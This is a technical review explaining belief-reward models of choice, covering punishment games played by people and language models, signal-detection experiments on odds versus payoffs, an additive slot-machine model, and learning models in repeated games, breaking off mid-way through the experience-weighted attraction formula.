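# Belief-reward models of decision-making in people and language models

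## What it means for belief to outweigh reward

Belief-reward models are formulas that predict a decision from two quantities: what the decision-maker believes, and what it stands to gain or lose. Each quantity has a weight, which researchers estimate from recorded decisions. Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have fitted such formulas to people who gamble, play repeated games or give up money for the sake of fairness. Since 2024, some have also fitted them to language models, the AI systems that produce text in reply to a prompt. Some researchers conclude that belief counts for more than reward, but what this means depends heavily on how they define "belief" and "counts for more".

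Economists call it third-party punishment when an observer with no stake in a division punishes the person who made it. In the game used by Lei, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?*, the first player divides 30 points between himself and a second player, while the observer has 10 points of her own. If she accepts the division, she keeps her 10 points. If she punishes the first player, he loses everything he took and she gives up between 1 and 9 points. For example, if he keeps 27 points and she gives up 4 to punish him, she ends with 6 points instead of 10. The study put both people and language models in the observer's place. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), where accepting the split brought a $10 reward, several language models also chose to punish.

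Belief-reward models estimate weights rather than just counting punishments because different motives can produce the same count. An observer who punishes in half the rounds may hate unfairness and also watch her points closely, or she may care little about either and choose more or less at random. These two observers would react very differently if punishing took twice as many points, and predicting that requires an estimate of how strongly each consideration moves them.

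Asking people how much each consideration matters to them is no substitute for estimating its weight from their choices. In *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, physicians rated seven considerations almost equally, with 15.8% of the total going to a drug's efficacy and 15.6% to the safety of the fetus. In choices between hypothetical treatments, fetal safety accounted for 71% of the measured importance and efficacy for less than 6%. The two methods plainly measure different things, and neither set of figures is necessarily the true one.

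### Two senses of belief

In ordinary English, the observer may "believe" both that the first player kept more than 20 points and that people who do that deserve punishment. The first belief is a credence, a probability she assigns to a state of the world or an outcome, which someone can check by counting the points. The second is a normative belief, a conviction about what is right or fair. It can be strong or weak, but counting the points can't show that it is accurate.

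Credence plays almost no role in the punishment game because the observer sees the split and knows the price of punishing, and punishment always works. So a large weight on belief in a study of this game is a weight on normative belief. Studies of gambling are nearly always about credence. Because both are called "belief", it is easy to forget that a finding about one is not evidence about the other without further argument.

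Credence and normative belief also differ in how they can be measured. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the standard methods for measuring credence in people. One is to offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and see which the person takes. Another is to pay for a forecast. A person who reports credence *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it turns out false. Someone who is 70% confident can expect 79 cents by reporting 70% and only 70 cents by claiming certainty, so honest reporting earns more. Nothing comparable exists for normative belief, because no later fact determines what to pay.

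Neither method carries over to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot receive the money, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. They raise this as a difficulty for measuring belief, but it is at least as much of a difficulty for measuring reward. A prompt that offers ten points only describes a reward, and only the model's choices could show whether that description affects it the way a payoff affects a person.

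### Multiplying and adding

In the standard theory of rational choice, belief and reward do not compete. Expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets it out, scores an act by taking each possible outcome, multiplying its probability by its utility (a number for how much the agent prefers it), and adding up the products:

EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o)

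Many theorists read the probability as the agent's credence, which then multiplies the reward. If utility is proportional to money, an 80% chance of €5 is worth the same as a 40% chance of €10, and halving the probability reduces a gamble's value as much as halving the prize does.

If credence has a weight *a* and reward a weight *b*, the formula becomes *a* × credence × *b* × reward, and only the product *ab* affects what the agent chooses. A belief weight of 6 with a reward weight of 1 predicts the same behaviour as a belief weight of 1 with a reward weight of 6, so no amount of data could distinguish them. There is therefore no general sense in which credence or reward dominates, although one of them can settle a particular decision, as credence does when two gambles offer the same prize at different odds.

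Comparing the sizes of the numbers would not help either, because the unit and zero point of utility are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change which acts are best under the theory.

In this scheme, the observer's conviction about fairness is part of her utility. Expected utility theory does not require selfish preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so she may prefer the outcome in which the greedy player leaves with nothing. A contest between normative belief and reward is then between two parts of her utility and does not involve her credences. Such a contest is legitimate, but it differs from one between what she thinks is true and what she wants.

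Other models of choice do set credence against reward, by adding them:

value = belief weight × belief + reward weight × reward

In an additive model, belief and reward each contribute regardless of the other's size, so one can ask which contributes more. In a multiplicative model, raising the chance of winning by 10 percentage points is worth 20 cents when the prize is €2 and €1 when it is €10, whereas in an additive model it is worth the same for both prizes.

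Rouault, Drugowitsch and Koechlin (2019), in *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making*, tested how 22 people combined beliefs and rewards when choosing between two slot machines. If people multiplied the two, beliefs would influence their choices more as the stakes rose. The participants' choices did not show this pattern, and an additive formula fitted them better. It gave a weight of 0.69 to the belief about which machine currently paid out more often and 0.31 to the rewards.

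It would be natural to compare 0.69 with one half. Rouault and colleagues compare it with 0.375, and the reason is worth following. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, so even complete certainty about which was which gave a difference in odds of only 0.6. Their formula also rescales the two rewards so that they sum to one. Write *v* for the rescaled rewards, *P* for the probabilities of a payout and *B* for the credences that each machine is the better one. Then the multiplicative rule itself turns into a sum:

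*P*₁*v*₁ − *P*₂*v*₂ = ½ × [(*v*₁ − *v*₂) + 0.6 × (*B*₁ − *B*₂)]

The terms in the brackets have weights of 1 and 0.6, or 0.625 and 0.375 when scaled to sum to one. So a person who multiplied credence by rescaled reward, as the theory prescribes, would show a belief weight of 0.375. A weight of 0.45 would mean that belief had more influence than it should, even though the weight is less than half. A belief weight can be interpreted only by comparing it with a benchmark, which comes from the design of the experiment.

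### From values to choices

Back to the observer. Let severity run from 0 for an even split to 1 for a first player who takes everything, so that keeping 27 points of 30 scores 0.8. And suppose, purely for illustration, that

value of punishing = 2 × severity − 0.3 × price

The 2 is the belief weight, in the normative sense: it expresses how far a given unfairness moves her. The 0.3 is the reward weight, and reward here means the payoff at stake in this round. (BREM, the model that Lei and colleagues built for the game, instead uses the reward accumulated in earlier rounds, and lets the strength of the belief drift as play goes on.)

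At a price of 4 the value is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, and at a price of 8 it is 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8. People are not perfectly consistent, though, so a model of choice has to turn these values into probabilities. The usual device is the logistic choice rule:

probability of punishing = 1 / (1 + e^(−value))

A value of zero gives a probability of one half. The probability rises towards 1 as the value increases and falls towards 0 as it decreases. For this observer, the probability is about 0.60 at a price of 4 points and 0.31 at a price of 8. She is indifferent at a price of 1.6 / 0.3, or about 5.3 points, where the two terms cancel.

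In practice, researchers don't know the weights of 2 and 0.3. They see only the decisions and estimate the weights from them, generally by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed decisions most probable. Say she punishes at a price of 4 and accepts at a price of 8. With weights of 2 and 0.3, the probability of both decisions is 0.60 × 0.69, or about 0.41. With weights of 1 and 0.3 it is about 0.33, so the first pair of weights fits the decisions better. A computer makes the same comparison for many candidate weights, using all the decisions.

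A formula with more weights can always fit at least as well as the same formula with fewer, even when the extra weights capture only chance variation. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this. It is twice the number of fitted weights minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood, and lower is better. An additional term therefore improves the AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. Rouault and colleagues use the similar Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each weight more heavily when there are more than a handful of decisions.

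### Four meanings of "outweighs"

This observer's belief weight is 2 and her reward weight is 0.3, but that ratio of nearly seven doesn't necessarily mean that fairness outweighs points for her.

Quoting the price in hundredths of a point turns a price of 4 into 400, so the reward weight has to fall to 0.003 to keep the formula the same. The value of punishing is still 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, she still punishes with probability 0.60, and all her other choices stay the same. Yet her belief weight is now 667 times her reward weight. If the price stays in points and severity is scored from 0 to 100 instead, the belief weight falls to 0.02 and the reward weight is 15 times the belief weight. The larger coefficient is therefore not evidence that either belief or reward outweighs the other until someone has justified the units, and severity of unfairness has no natural unit.

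Coefficients can also mislead when one compares agents. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that all of a person's coefficients shrink together when factors outside the formula have more influence on her choices. A more erratic observer might have weights of 1 and 0.15. She would punish with probability 0.55 at a price of 4 and 0.40 at a price of 8, and her indifference price would still be 5.3 points. Her belief weight is half as large, but she trades fairness against points at the same rate. Belief weights of 2 for one language model and 1 for another would therefore not establish that the first cares more about fairness, since the second's choices might just be noisier.

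One fix is to ask which term made the **larger contribution**, meaning which one moved the observed choices more. A common way to compute a term's contribution is to multiply its coefficient by the range over which the quantity varied. *Using discrete choice experiment to investigate public preferences for osteoporosis community-level management* uses this method, dividing each attribute's range of utility by the sum of all the ranges to give a percentage. The 71% for fetal safety is the same kind of figure.

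Suppose the observer sees severities of 0.2 and 0.8 and prices of 4 and 8. Multiplying each coefficient by its range gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for severity and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for price, so the two contribute equally. Changing the units to hundredths of a point doesn't affect this, because the coefficient shrinks by the same factor as the range grows.

The choice of prices does matter. If the experimenter had offered only prices of 5 and 6, the contribution of price would have dropped to 0.3 and fairness would have made up 80% of the total, even though the observer's weights were the same. People who design such experiments know this problem, and *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* reports evidence that adding levels to an attribute raises its measured importance. Converting a variable into standard deviations, as Lei and colleagues do with accumulated reward for "commensurate scaling",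 causes the same problem. The coefficient no longer depends on whether the experimenter counts in points or hundredths, but it now depends on how widely the rewards varied.

The **exchange rate** avoids this. It is the amount of reward that exactly offsets a given change in belief or in the severity of a violation. Here it is 2 / 0.3, or about 6.7 points for the whole distance from an even split to total greed, and 0.67 points for each tenth of that distance. Expressed in hundredths of a point, the figure is 667, but the amount of money is the same. The erratic observer has the same exchange rate as the steady one, because the noise shrinks both coefficients and cancels in the ratio. If the formula is right, the rate does not depend on which prices the experimenter chose, though a poor choice will make the estimate imprecise.

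The rate alone does not show whether belief outweighs reward. Giving up 5.3 points over a split of 27 to 3 can seem like a lot, since it is more than half of the observer's 10 points, or a little, since it is less than a fifth of the pot. Calling the rate favourable to belief requires a comparison, perhaps with another person in the same game or with a threshold fixed in advance.

Another problem is that the ratio becomes very large when an agent hardly responds to price, because its reward weight is then close to zero. A weight of 0.03 instead of 0.3 would imply that someone who holds 10 points is willing to pay 53. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) argue that the standard error of such a ratio, the usual measure of its uncertainty, is undefined whenever the true cost coefficient might lie arbitrarily near zero. Other specialists dispute this, but an exchange rate for an agent that ignores the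 price still deserves little confidence.

In the last sense, belief outweighs reward if removing it from the formula causes a **larger loss of fit** than removing reward does. To test this, a researcher fits the full formula, refits it once without belief and once without reward, and compares how much each omission raises the AIC. Suppose the steady observer makes 400 decisions, 100 at each combination of severities 0.2 and 0.8 with prices 4 and 8, and punishes in exactly the proportions the formula predicts. Each fitted formula also includes a constant for any general readiness to punish. Dropping either severity or price then raises the AIC by about 26. With prices of 5 and 6 instead, dropping severity raises it by about 29, while dropping price leaves it almost unchanged. A researcher with the second data set could correctly report that reward adds nothing to the prediction of her choices,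 though she would still stop punishing if the price went high enough.

The loss of fit, like the contribution, does not depend on the units, because a formula in hundredths of a point gives every decision the same probability as before. It also depends on the experiment's design, in some ways that the contribution does not. The gap in AIC grows with the number of decisions, so a gap of 200 in a large study may reflect a weaker influence than a gap of 20 in a small one. The loss of fit also depends on whether the two quantities vary separately. If the experimenter always pairs the worst splits with the lowest prices, either term can stand in for the other, and dropping one may barely worsen the fit even though the observer attends closely to both. A loss of fit from removing belief shows, by itself, only that belief matters. Rouault and colleagues found that their formula did worse without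 its belief term and also without its reward terms, so their case that belief outweighs reward rests on the comparison of 0.69 with 0.375.

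## Odds and payoffs in simple human choices

Psychologists have long tested whether people respond as strongly to odds as they do to money. In a typical experiment, a participant sees an ambiguous signal, decides which of two states produced it, and earns money if she is right. The experimenter can make one state more common, which should change her credence, or pay more for identifying it correctly, which changes her reward, meaning the payoff at stake on the current trial. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, specifies how much the odds and the payoffs should each count, so researchers have a benchmark before they collect data.

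### Where to draw the line

Suppose a person sees a dot on a screen and must say whether it belongs to group A or group B. A dots tend to fall on the left and B dots on the right, but the groups overlap in the middle. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio of the dot's position, which is the probability of that position for a B dot divided by its probability for an A dot. Correctly answering A earns *V*_A, correctly answering B earns *V*_B, and mistakes earn nothing.

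Once the participant has seen the dot, answering A is worth P(A | dot) × *V*_A on average, and answering B is worth P(B | dot) × *V*_B. She should therefore answer B when

P(B | dot) × *V*_B > P(A | dot) × *V*_A

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, says that P(B | dot) / P(A | dot) equals *L* × P(B) / P(A). P(A) and P(B) are the base rates, or how common each group is before anyone sees the dot. Substituting this and rearranging, she should answer B when

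*L* > [P(A) / P(B)] × [*V*_A / *V*_B]

The right-hand side is the optimal criterion. If A dots are three times as common as B dots and the pay is equal, the criterion is 3, so she should answer B only if the position is at least three times as probable for a B dot. If the groups are equally common but a correct A pays three times as much, the criterion is also 3. (Where mistakes cost money, *V*_A stands for the difference between being right and being wrong about an A dot, and *V*_B for the same difference with a B dot.)

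Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(criterion) = ln[P(A) / P(B)] + ln[*V*_A / *V*_B]

A real participant may respond too much or too little to either term. We can describe her by putting a belief weight *a* on the log odds and a reward weight *b* on the log payoff ratio. For the ideal participant, both weights are 1. Because *a* and *b* are powers to which she raises the odds and the payoff ratio, an experimenter can estimate them separately by varying one quantity at a time. Multipliers on credence and reward could not be separated this way, because expected utility theory multiplies credence by reward. The two weights also have no units, since a ratio of payoffs is the same in cents or euros, so they can be compared directly, which is rare in this field.

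### Eight people sorting dots

In an experiment at the University of Texas, eight participants each did this task under several combinations of odds and payoffs. They all sorted dots in a harder version, where the groups overlapped heavily, and an easier one, where the groups were further apart. With equal odds and equal pay, the best possible strategy gets 69% of the harder dots right and 86% of the easier ones.

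In one session, A dots were three times as common as B dots, and every correct answer earned 2 cents. In another, A and B dots were equally common, but a correct A earned 3 cents and a correct B earned 1 cent. The optimal criterion was 3 in both sessions, which meant answering A for every dot to the left of a line 46 pixels right of centre in the harder version, or about 21 pixels in the easier one. Participants sorted 480 dots with feedback after each answer and then 120 without, and the researchers estimated each person's criterion from the 120 answers without feedback.

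A participant's weight is the logarithm of a fitted criterion divided by the logarithm of 3. In the harder version, the weights averaged 0.98 for the odds and 0.47 for the payoffs. In the easier version, they averaged 1.02 for the odds and 0.60 for the payoffs. The odds had the larger weight in 12 of the 16 comparisons.

With so few people, one unusual participant can shift an average considerably. In the harder version, one person's payoff weight was close to 2, and another's was negative, which means that person moved the line in the wrong direction. The medians are less sensitive to such cases and, like the averages, are higher for odds than for payoffs. They are 0.79 for odds and 0.32 for payoffs in the harder version, and 0.93 and 0.74 in the easier one, where the gap is fairly small.

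The experiment also set odds and payoffs against each other. In some sessions one group was three times as common while the other paid three times as much, so the two terms cancelled and the optimal criterion was 1. Favouring the common group in these sessions meant giving more weight to the odds than to the money. The fitted criterion favoured the common group in 27 of 32 cases. In 17 cases, the researchers' best-fitting formula calculated the criterion from the participant's other sessions, so those cases are weaker evidence. In the other 15, the formula left the criterion free, and 14 of them favoured the common group.

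The need for free criteria points to a limit of this description. If each person had one fixed weight for odds and one for payoffs, their criteria in the simple sessions would predict their criterion in the mixed ones. This held in only about half of the cases. The weights usefully summarize what someone did in a particular session, but they do not reliably predict what the same person will do when odds and payoffs change together.

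Studies of people other than these eight show the same ordering. In a 1981 study, participants sorted five-digit numbers as the heights of men or women and came closer to the optimum when the odds were unequal than when the pay was. *Toward a unified theory of decision criterion learning in perceptual categorization* (Maddox, 2002) reviews a series of studies and concludes that people's criteria are nearly optimal when base rates are unequal but suboptimal when payoffs are unequal, even where the optimal criterion is identical. Nearly optimal criteria can still err in either direction. In one set of experiments with more complex categories, most participants behaved as if the difference in base rates were larger than it was, which corresponds to a belief weight above 1.

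Participants in these experiments have to learn the base rates from experience. If a participant thinks A dots are twice as common when they are three times as common, and uses that mistaken credence perfectly, her fitted belief weight will be 0.63. The weight therefore reflects both how well she has learned the odds and how strongly her credence affects her choices. Separating the two would require asking her to state her credence.

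It is fairly clear that odds and payoffs affect what a person decides but not what they see. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* compares their effects with those of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. The illusion changed both how people classified lines and how long they made them when reproducing them. Changing the base rates or payoffs had an even larger effect on the classifications but none on the reproductions.

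### Being right as a reward

Maddox, Bohil and their colleagues think participants respond properly to odds but too weakly to money because they want to be right as well as to be paid. The researchers call this the competition between reward and accuracy.

Earning the most money and getting the most dots right conflict only when payoffs are unequal. In the harder version of the dot task, the line that earns the most in the unequal-pay session gets only 61% of the dots right, because it gets many of the lower-paying B dots wrong in order to get nearly all of the higher-paying A dots right. A line in the centre would get 69% right. When the odds are unequal instead, the line that earns the most money also gets the most dots right, at 78%. Someone who cares about both money and accuracy will therefore fall short of the highest-earning line when payoffs are unequal, but has no reason to do so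 when odds are unequal.

In the formal version of this account, a participant's line is a weighted average of two others:

line = *w* × (most accurate line) + (1 − *w*) × (most lucrative line)

With *w* = 0 she cares only about money, and with *w* = 1 she ignores the difference in pay. The account predicts that people in the unequal-pay sessions will get more answers right than someone who cared only about money would, and the eight participants did.

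A more demanding test is to make accuracy less appealing and see whether payoffs then influence choices more. The usual feedback tells a participant what she earned and what the correct answer would have earned, which reminds her of every mistake. In *Feedback effects on cost–benefit learning in perceptual categorization* (2001), Maddox and Bohil replaced the second figure with the earnings of an ideal money-maximizer facing the same signal. If that ideal player also got the answer wrong, the participant saw that even perfect play would have earned nothing. With this feedback, participants' lines moved closer to the one that earns the most money. The improvement was much larger with signals that were hard to distinguish, where maximizing money lowers accuracy by about 8 percentage points, than with easier ones, where it lowers accuracy by about 3 points.

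Another eight people later repeated the comparison in a simulated medical diagnosis task. The results for the position of the line were similar, but the improvement in earnings was less certain (p = 0.08). The most telling result comes from a further experiment that tested both kinds of feedback with unequal odds as well as unequal pay. Showing people the ideal player's earnings helped their performance only when the pay was unequal. If better feedback helped in general, performance would have improved in both conditions, so this is good evidence that reward and accuracy compete.

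Even the usual feedback is hard to give without revealing whether a response was correct. In the kind of task that *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* describes, correct responses usually earn a reward, while incorrect ones bring a punishment or nothing. If every correct response earns a reward, a participant who receives nothing knows she was wrong, even if no one tells her the answer.

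The diagnosis experiment also tested the effect of subtracting one point from every payoff. Rewards of 3 and 1 with nothing for a mistake became rewards of 2 and 0 with a loss of 1 for a mistake. This should have made no difference, because the gaps between the payoffs for right and wrong answers are the same and the optimal criterion stays at 3. But participants came closer to the best possible score without the penalties. The researchers had predicted this because they expected losing points to make people more concerned about mistakes, although the effect on participants' criterion depended on how hard the signals were to distinguish.

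If people value being right, the low payoff weight does not mean they care too little about reward. Suppose a participant values each correct answer at 2 cents on top of her pay. In the unequal-pay session, a correct A is then worth 5 cents to her and a correct B is worth 3, so her best criterion is 5/3. An experimenter who counts only the money would give her a payoff weight of 0.46, almost exactly the average in the harder version. In the unequal-odds session, every correct answer is worth 4 cents to her and her criterion is still 3, so her belief weight is 1. She treats credence and reward exactly as expected utility theory prescribes, and her payoff weight is lower than her belief weight only because the experimenter left out the value she places on being right.

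This calculation does not explain why the average payoff weight was higher, at 0.60, in the easier version. A fixed bonus for being right would produce the same weight in both versions, so something else must have made people respond more to payoffs when the dots were easier to sort.

### Flat payoff curves

The other explanation is that people stop adjusting once adjusting further would barely increase their earnings. In the harder version with unequal pay, a participant who ignores the difference in pay and uses a criterion of 1 earns about 166 cents over 120 dots. She earns about 184.5 cents with a criterion of 2, and about 186.6 with the optimal criterion of 3. Moving from 2 to 3 adds only about two cents, a gain that chance variation in the dots would easily hide. Psychologists call this the flat-maxima hypothesis, because a graph of earnings against the position of the line is almost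 flat near its highest point.

The curve is steeper in the easier version. If the line is half a standard deviation (21 pixels) short of the optimum, a participant loses about 6 cents over 120 dots in the easier version and about 3 cents in the harder one. Someone who learns from changes in her earnings should therefore end up closer to the optimum in the easier version, and the eight participants generally did. For six of the eight, a model in which the person stopped at the same steepness in both versions fitted better than one in which the person used the same criterion in both. The results also suggest that earlier studies exaggerated how badly people use odds and payoffs, because many used signals about as hard to distinguish as the harder dots.

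However, flat curves cannot explain why odds have more influence than payoffs, because the curves for the two sessions are identical. The A dots contribute up to 1.5 cents per trial on average, whether they make up three quarters of the total and pay 2 cents or make up half and pay 3 cents. The B dots contribute up to half a cent in both cases. Any line therefore earns the same amount in both sessions, and a person who considered only her earnings would choose the same line.

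The desire to be right explains the gap between odds and payoffs, and the flat curve explains why performance improves when the signals are easier to distinguish. Maddox combines the two accounts in one theory, in which the shape of the curve determines where a participant thinks the line that earns the most is, and her desire to be right then leads her to move away from it.

In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025) describe mounting evidence that the criterion is highly dynamic and that observers adjust it flexibly, whereas signal detection theory usually assumes it stays fixed. A single fitted criterion would then be an average over many positions. In the diagnosis experiment, the weight on accuracy declined with training when participants saw the ideal player's earnings,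 which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. A payoff weight of 0.47 after a few hundred trials might have been higher after a few thousand.

### Adding credences to rewards

In the dot task, participants can multiply odds by payoffs and still produce weights that add, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. Rouault and colleagues argue for the more radical possibility that people do not multiply at all. Their experiment with two slot machines also involves credence, but participants had to keep revising it.

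On each trial, both machines displayed an amount between €2 and €10, and the participant chose one. One machine paid its displayed amount, give or take a euro, on 80% of trials, and the other on 20%. These odds switched between the machines without warning every 16 to 28 trials. Each participant made 400 choices on each of three days and received the winnings from eight randomly drawn trials per day in addition to the basic payment. The researchers recruited 25 people aged 20 to 25 and excluded three who performed no better than chance.

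An ideal player updates her credence after every trial. Suppose she starts at 50% and the square machine pays out. A payout is four times as likely from the better machine as from the worse one, so her credence that the square machine is better rises to 80%. She then allows for a 5% chance that the machines have just swapped, which lowers her credence to 77% before the next trial. A second payout from the square machine raises it to 93%. A failure to pay is equally strong evidence against a machine. Because one machine is always good when the other is bad, she learns the same amount whichever she chooses, so she never needs to give up money to explore.

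On one day, the displayed amounts were unrelated to the machines' payout rates. On another, the better machine tended to display higher amounts, and on the remaining day it tended to display lower ones. The amounts were therefore equally informative about the machines on these last two days, but in opposite directions. This helped to separate inference about the machines from a tendency to repeat choices that had recently paid well.

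Rouault and colleagues compared several ways in which people might turn this information into choices. In the ideal model, people form credences as above, work out each machine's chance of paying, multiply that chance by the displayed amount, and choose the machine with the larger product. In a distortion model, people also multiply, but they may misjudge the chances and value money less than in proportion to its amount. This is the usual explanation for why people depart from expected utility theory. A third model adds reinforcement learning to the distortions, so a machine becomes more attractive after good payouts regardless of what the person believes about it.

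The winning model is the additive formula, with weights of 0.69 on credence and 0.31 on rescaled reward, and it has no distortions.

The distortion model reproduced the participants' average choices about as well as the additive model did, both after the machines swapped roles and across different amounts of money. But it wrongly predicted that credence would matter more at higher stakes. Across the 22 people, the additive model had a better Bayesian information criterion than the distortion model, with or without reinforcement learning (p < 0.005 for each comparison). The researchers also simulated choices from both models and confirmed that each model fitted its own data better than the other did, so the experiment could distinguish them.

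### How adding produces caution

Suppose a participant is certain which machine is better. The better one offers an 80% chance of €2, and the other offers a 20% chance of €8. Both are worth €1.60 on average, so a person who cared only about the average would be indifferent.

The rescaled offers are 0.2 and 0.8. Leaving aside the machines' past payouts, the fitted formula gives:

- €2 from the better machine: 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.75
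- €8 from the other machine: 0.69 × 0 + 0.31 × 0.8 = 0.25

She strongly prefers the safer option. With the benchmark weight of 0.375 on credence, both options would score 0.50, and someone who ideally multiplied credence by rescaled reward would also value them equally. Her preference for safety comes entirely from the extra weight she puts on credence. Expected utility theory usually attributes the same caution to each additional euro being worth less than the last. Rouault and colleagues think much of it comes from the weight on credence.

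If the second machine offered €1,000, a prize outside the range of the experiment, its score under the formula would rise only to about 0.31, and the participant would still choose the machine with an 80% chance of €2. No prize could change her choice, because the rescaled reward can never exceed 1. Hardly anyone would behave like this. The additive formula may describe choices between offers of €2 and €10 well, but at least with these weights, it cannot be a general account of how people combine credence with money.

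### What the weight of 0.69 depends on

Participants did not become more sensitive to credence when the total on offer rose, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they added belief and reward instead of multiplying them. Someone who rescaled the two offers and then multiplied each by its chance of paying would show the same pattern, because doubling both offers leaves the rescaled amounts unchanged. However, that person's belief weight would be 0.375, while the participants' was 0.69.

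Exaggerated odds alone do not explain how a person who multiplies rescaled rewards could have the fitted belief weight of 0.69. If she thought that the better machine paid 95% of the time and the other 5%, her weight would be 0.47. If she thought that one always paid and the other never did, it would be 0.5, the maximum. The fitted weight has a standard error of 0.06, so it is about three standard errors above that maximum.

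Distorted probabilities might still fit a different kind of multiplicative model. All the multiplicative models that Rouault and colleagues tested against their own take the difference between the two products. A participant could instead respond to their ratio, as the logarithms in signal detection theory do. Doubling both offers would not affect her choices either. If she exaggerated the odds to 95% against 5%, she would treat the better machine as 19 times as likely to pay. Since the offers differed by a factor of at most five, no offer in the experiment could outweigh her belief once she was certain. She would appear to put far too much weight on belief, even though she multiplied. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the standard distortion model, but not necessarily against multiplication itself.

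The reward term in the additive model combines the amount now on display with a running average of what each machine has paid before, and the running average received 80% of the weight. Because the term is mostly reward history, people must have responded less strongly to the amount on display than the weight of 0.31 suggests.

Reward history also overlaps with belief. A machine that pays often builds up a high running average, and a sensible person will also believe it is the better machine. The design reduced this overlap, and in the researchers' analysis of the brain scans, the credence and reward measures shared only 17% of their variance. Still, part of the model's reward measure could just as well be a rough record of the odds.

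The comparison with 0.375 also relies on the rescaling, and the evidence that people rescale is weak. Removing rescaling from the model made the fit worse, but only at p = 0.05 on a one-tailed test, which counts only departures in the expected direction. The evidence that the participants used both credence and reward is much stronger than the evidence for the scale on which credence had the greater weight.

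### Brain scans and reaction times

Rouault and colleagues scanned the participants' brains as they chose, and analysed data from 21 of the 22. They reasoned that a region involved in making the choice should be less active when the choice is easy. If credence and reward add, activity should fall as the chosen machine's credence or rescaled reward rises, and neither effect should depend on the other. They found this pattern in only one part of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsomedial region, towards the top of the frontal lobes near the midline.

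Activity in a lower region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, tracked how clearly credence favoured one machine over the other, regardless of which one the participant chose. This response was larger in people with a higher belief weight, but the correlation (0.44, p = 0.048) is weak evidence in a sample of this size. The researchers found no region whose activity followed the distorted probabilities of the rival model.

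These results agree with the additive model but are not a fully independent test of it, because the researchers fitted that model to the choices to get the quantities they looked for in the scans. Reaction times provide a more independent check because they were not used in the fitting. Participants chose faster when the machine they picked had a higher credence or a higher rescaled reward. The effects did not depend on each other, and the effect of credence was larger (p < 0.05).

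Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and Alexander (2022), in *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information*, show that this sort of analysis can easily go wrong. Twenty people chose among three decks of cards, and their choices were influenced by both reward and the chance to learn about a deck. When the researchers analysed reward and information separately, the ventromedial cortex and the dorsal anterior cingulate, which belongs to Rouault and colleagues' dorsomedial region, each seemed to respond to both. Once they removed the overlap between reward and information, the ventromedial cortex tracked only reward and the cingulate tracked only information. Their simulations of two completely separate systems produced the same false impression of shared activity.

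Rouault and colleagues had guarded against this problem by entering credence and reward into the same analysis and attributing their shared variance to neither. The two studies also examined different quantities. The value of information is how much a choice would teach someone, while credence is what she already thinks, so the card experiment neither replicates nor refutes the additive model. It does make it more plausible that people evaluate reward alongside other considerations and do not always reduce everything to a single expected payoff first.

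Rouault and colleagues cite three earlier studies of people and monkeys in which a weighted sum of reward and probability happened to fit choices better than their product did. None of the studies controlled for distorted probabilities, how beliefs formed, or the influence of past rewards, so they are suggestive evidence for adding at best.

The researchers also describe the belief in their model as somewhat special because it concerns which machine pays more often. Believing that a machine is better is already a reason to find it attractive, and they suggest that the belief acts as a kind of value in its own right. They leave open whether people would add beliefs to rewards in the same way if the beliefs were about the size of a prize or the identity of an option.

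## Learning from payoffs or from beliefs about opponents in repeated games

In repeated games, it is as hard to tell whether past payoffs or beliefs drive a player's choices as it was in the slot-machine experiment. A player who keeps making the same move may be repeating it because it has earned good payoffs, or because she has predicted what her opponent will do and worked out the best reply.

In this literature, a "belief" is a credence about the opponent's next move. A "reward" is the payoff from a single round, either the one a player receives or the one she would have received from a move she did not make, which economists call a forgone payoff.

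### Repeating what paid and predicting the opponent

In the simplest account, reinforcement learning, a player keeps a score for each move. After every round she adds the payoff she received to the score of the move she made, and she is more likely to choose moves with high scores. She doesn't need to know what her opponent did, or even that she has an opponent.

In belief learning, a player uses her opponent's past moves to predict his next one. In the classic version, fictitious play, she counts how often he has made each move, treats those frequencies as the probabilities of his next move, and chooses the move with the highest expected payoff. In weighted fictitious play, older rounds count for less. In the extreme case, Cournot best response, she considers only the last round and expects him to repeat that move.

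These two players reason very differently, but they can be hard to tell apart from their play. Feltovich (2000), in *Reinforcement-based vs. Belief-based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric-information Games*, ran an experiment to compare the two accounts and found that their predictions were qualitatively similar. Under both, play cycles around the Nash equilibrium, the combination of strategies at which neither player can gain by changing only her own.

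### The experience-weighted attraction model

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two accounts in one formula, usually shortened to EWA. Each move *j* has an attraction *A*_j, which is the player's current score for it. She also has an experience weight *N*, which measures how much past experience her attractions rest on. After round *t*, she updates both:

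*N*(*t*) = *ρ* × *N*(*t* − 1) + 1

*A*_j(*t*) = [*φ* × *N*(*t* − 1) × *A*_j(*t* − 1) + *w*_j × *π*_j(*t*)] / *N*(*t*)

Here *π*_j(*t*) is what move *j* would have earned against the move the opponent made. The weight *w*_j is 1 if the player chose *j* and *δ* otherwise, so a received payoff counts in full and a forgone payoff counts at a fraction *δ* of its value.

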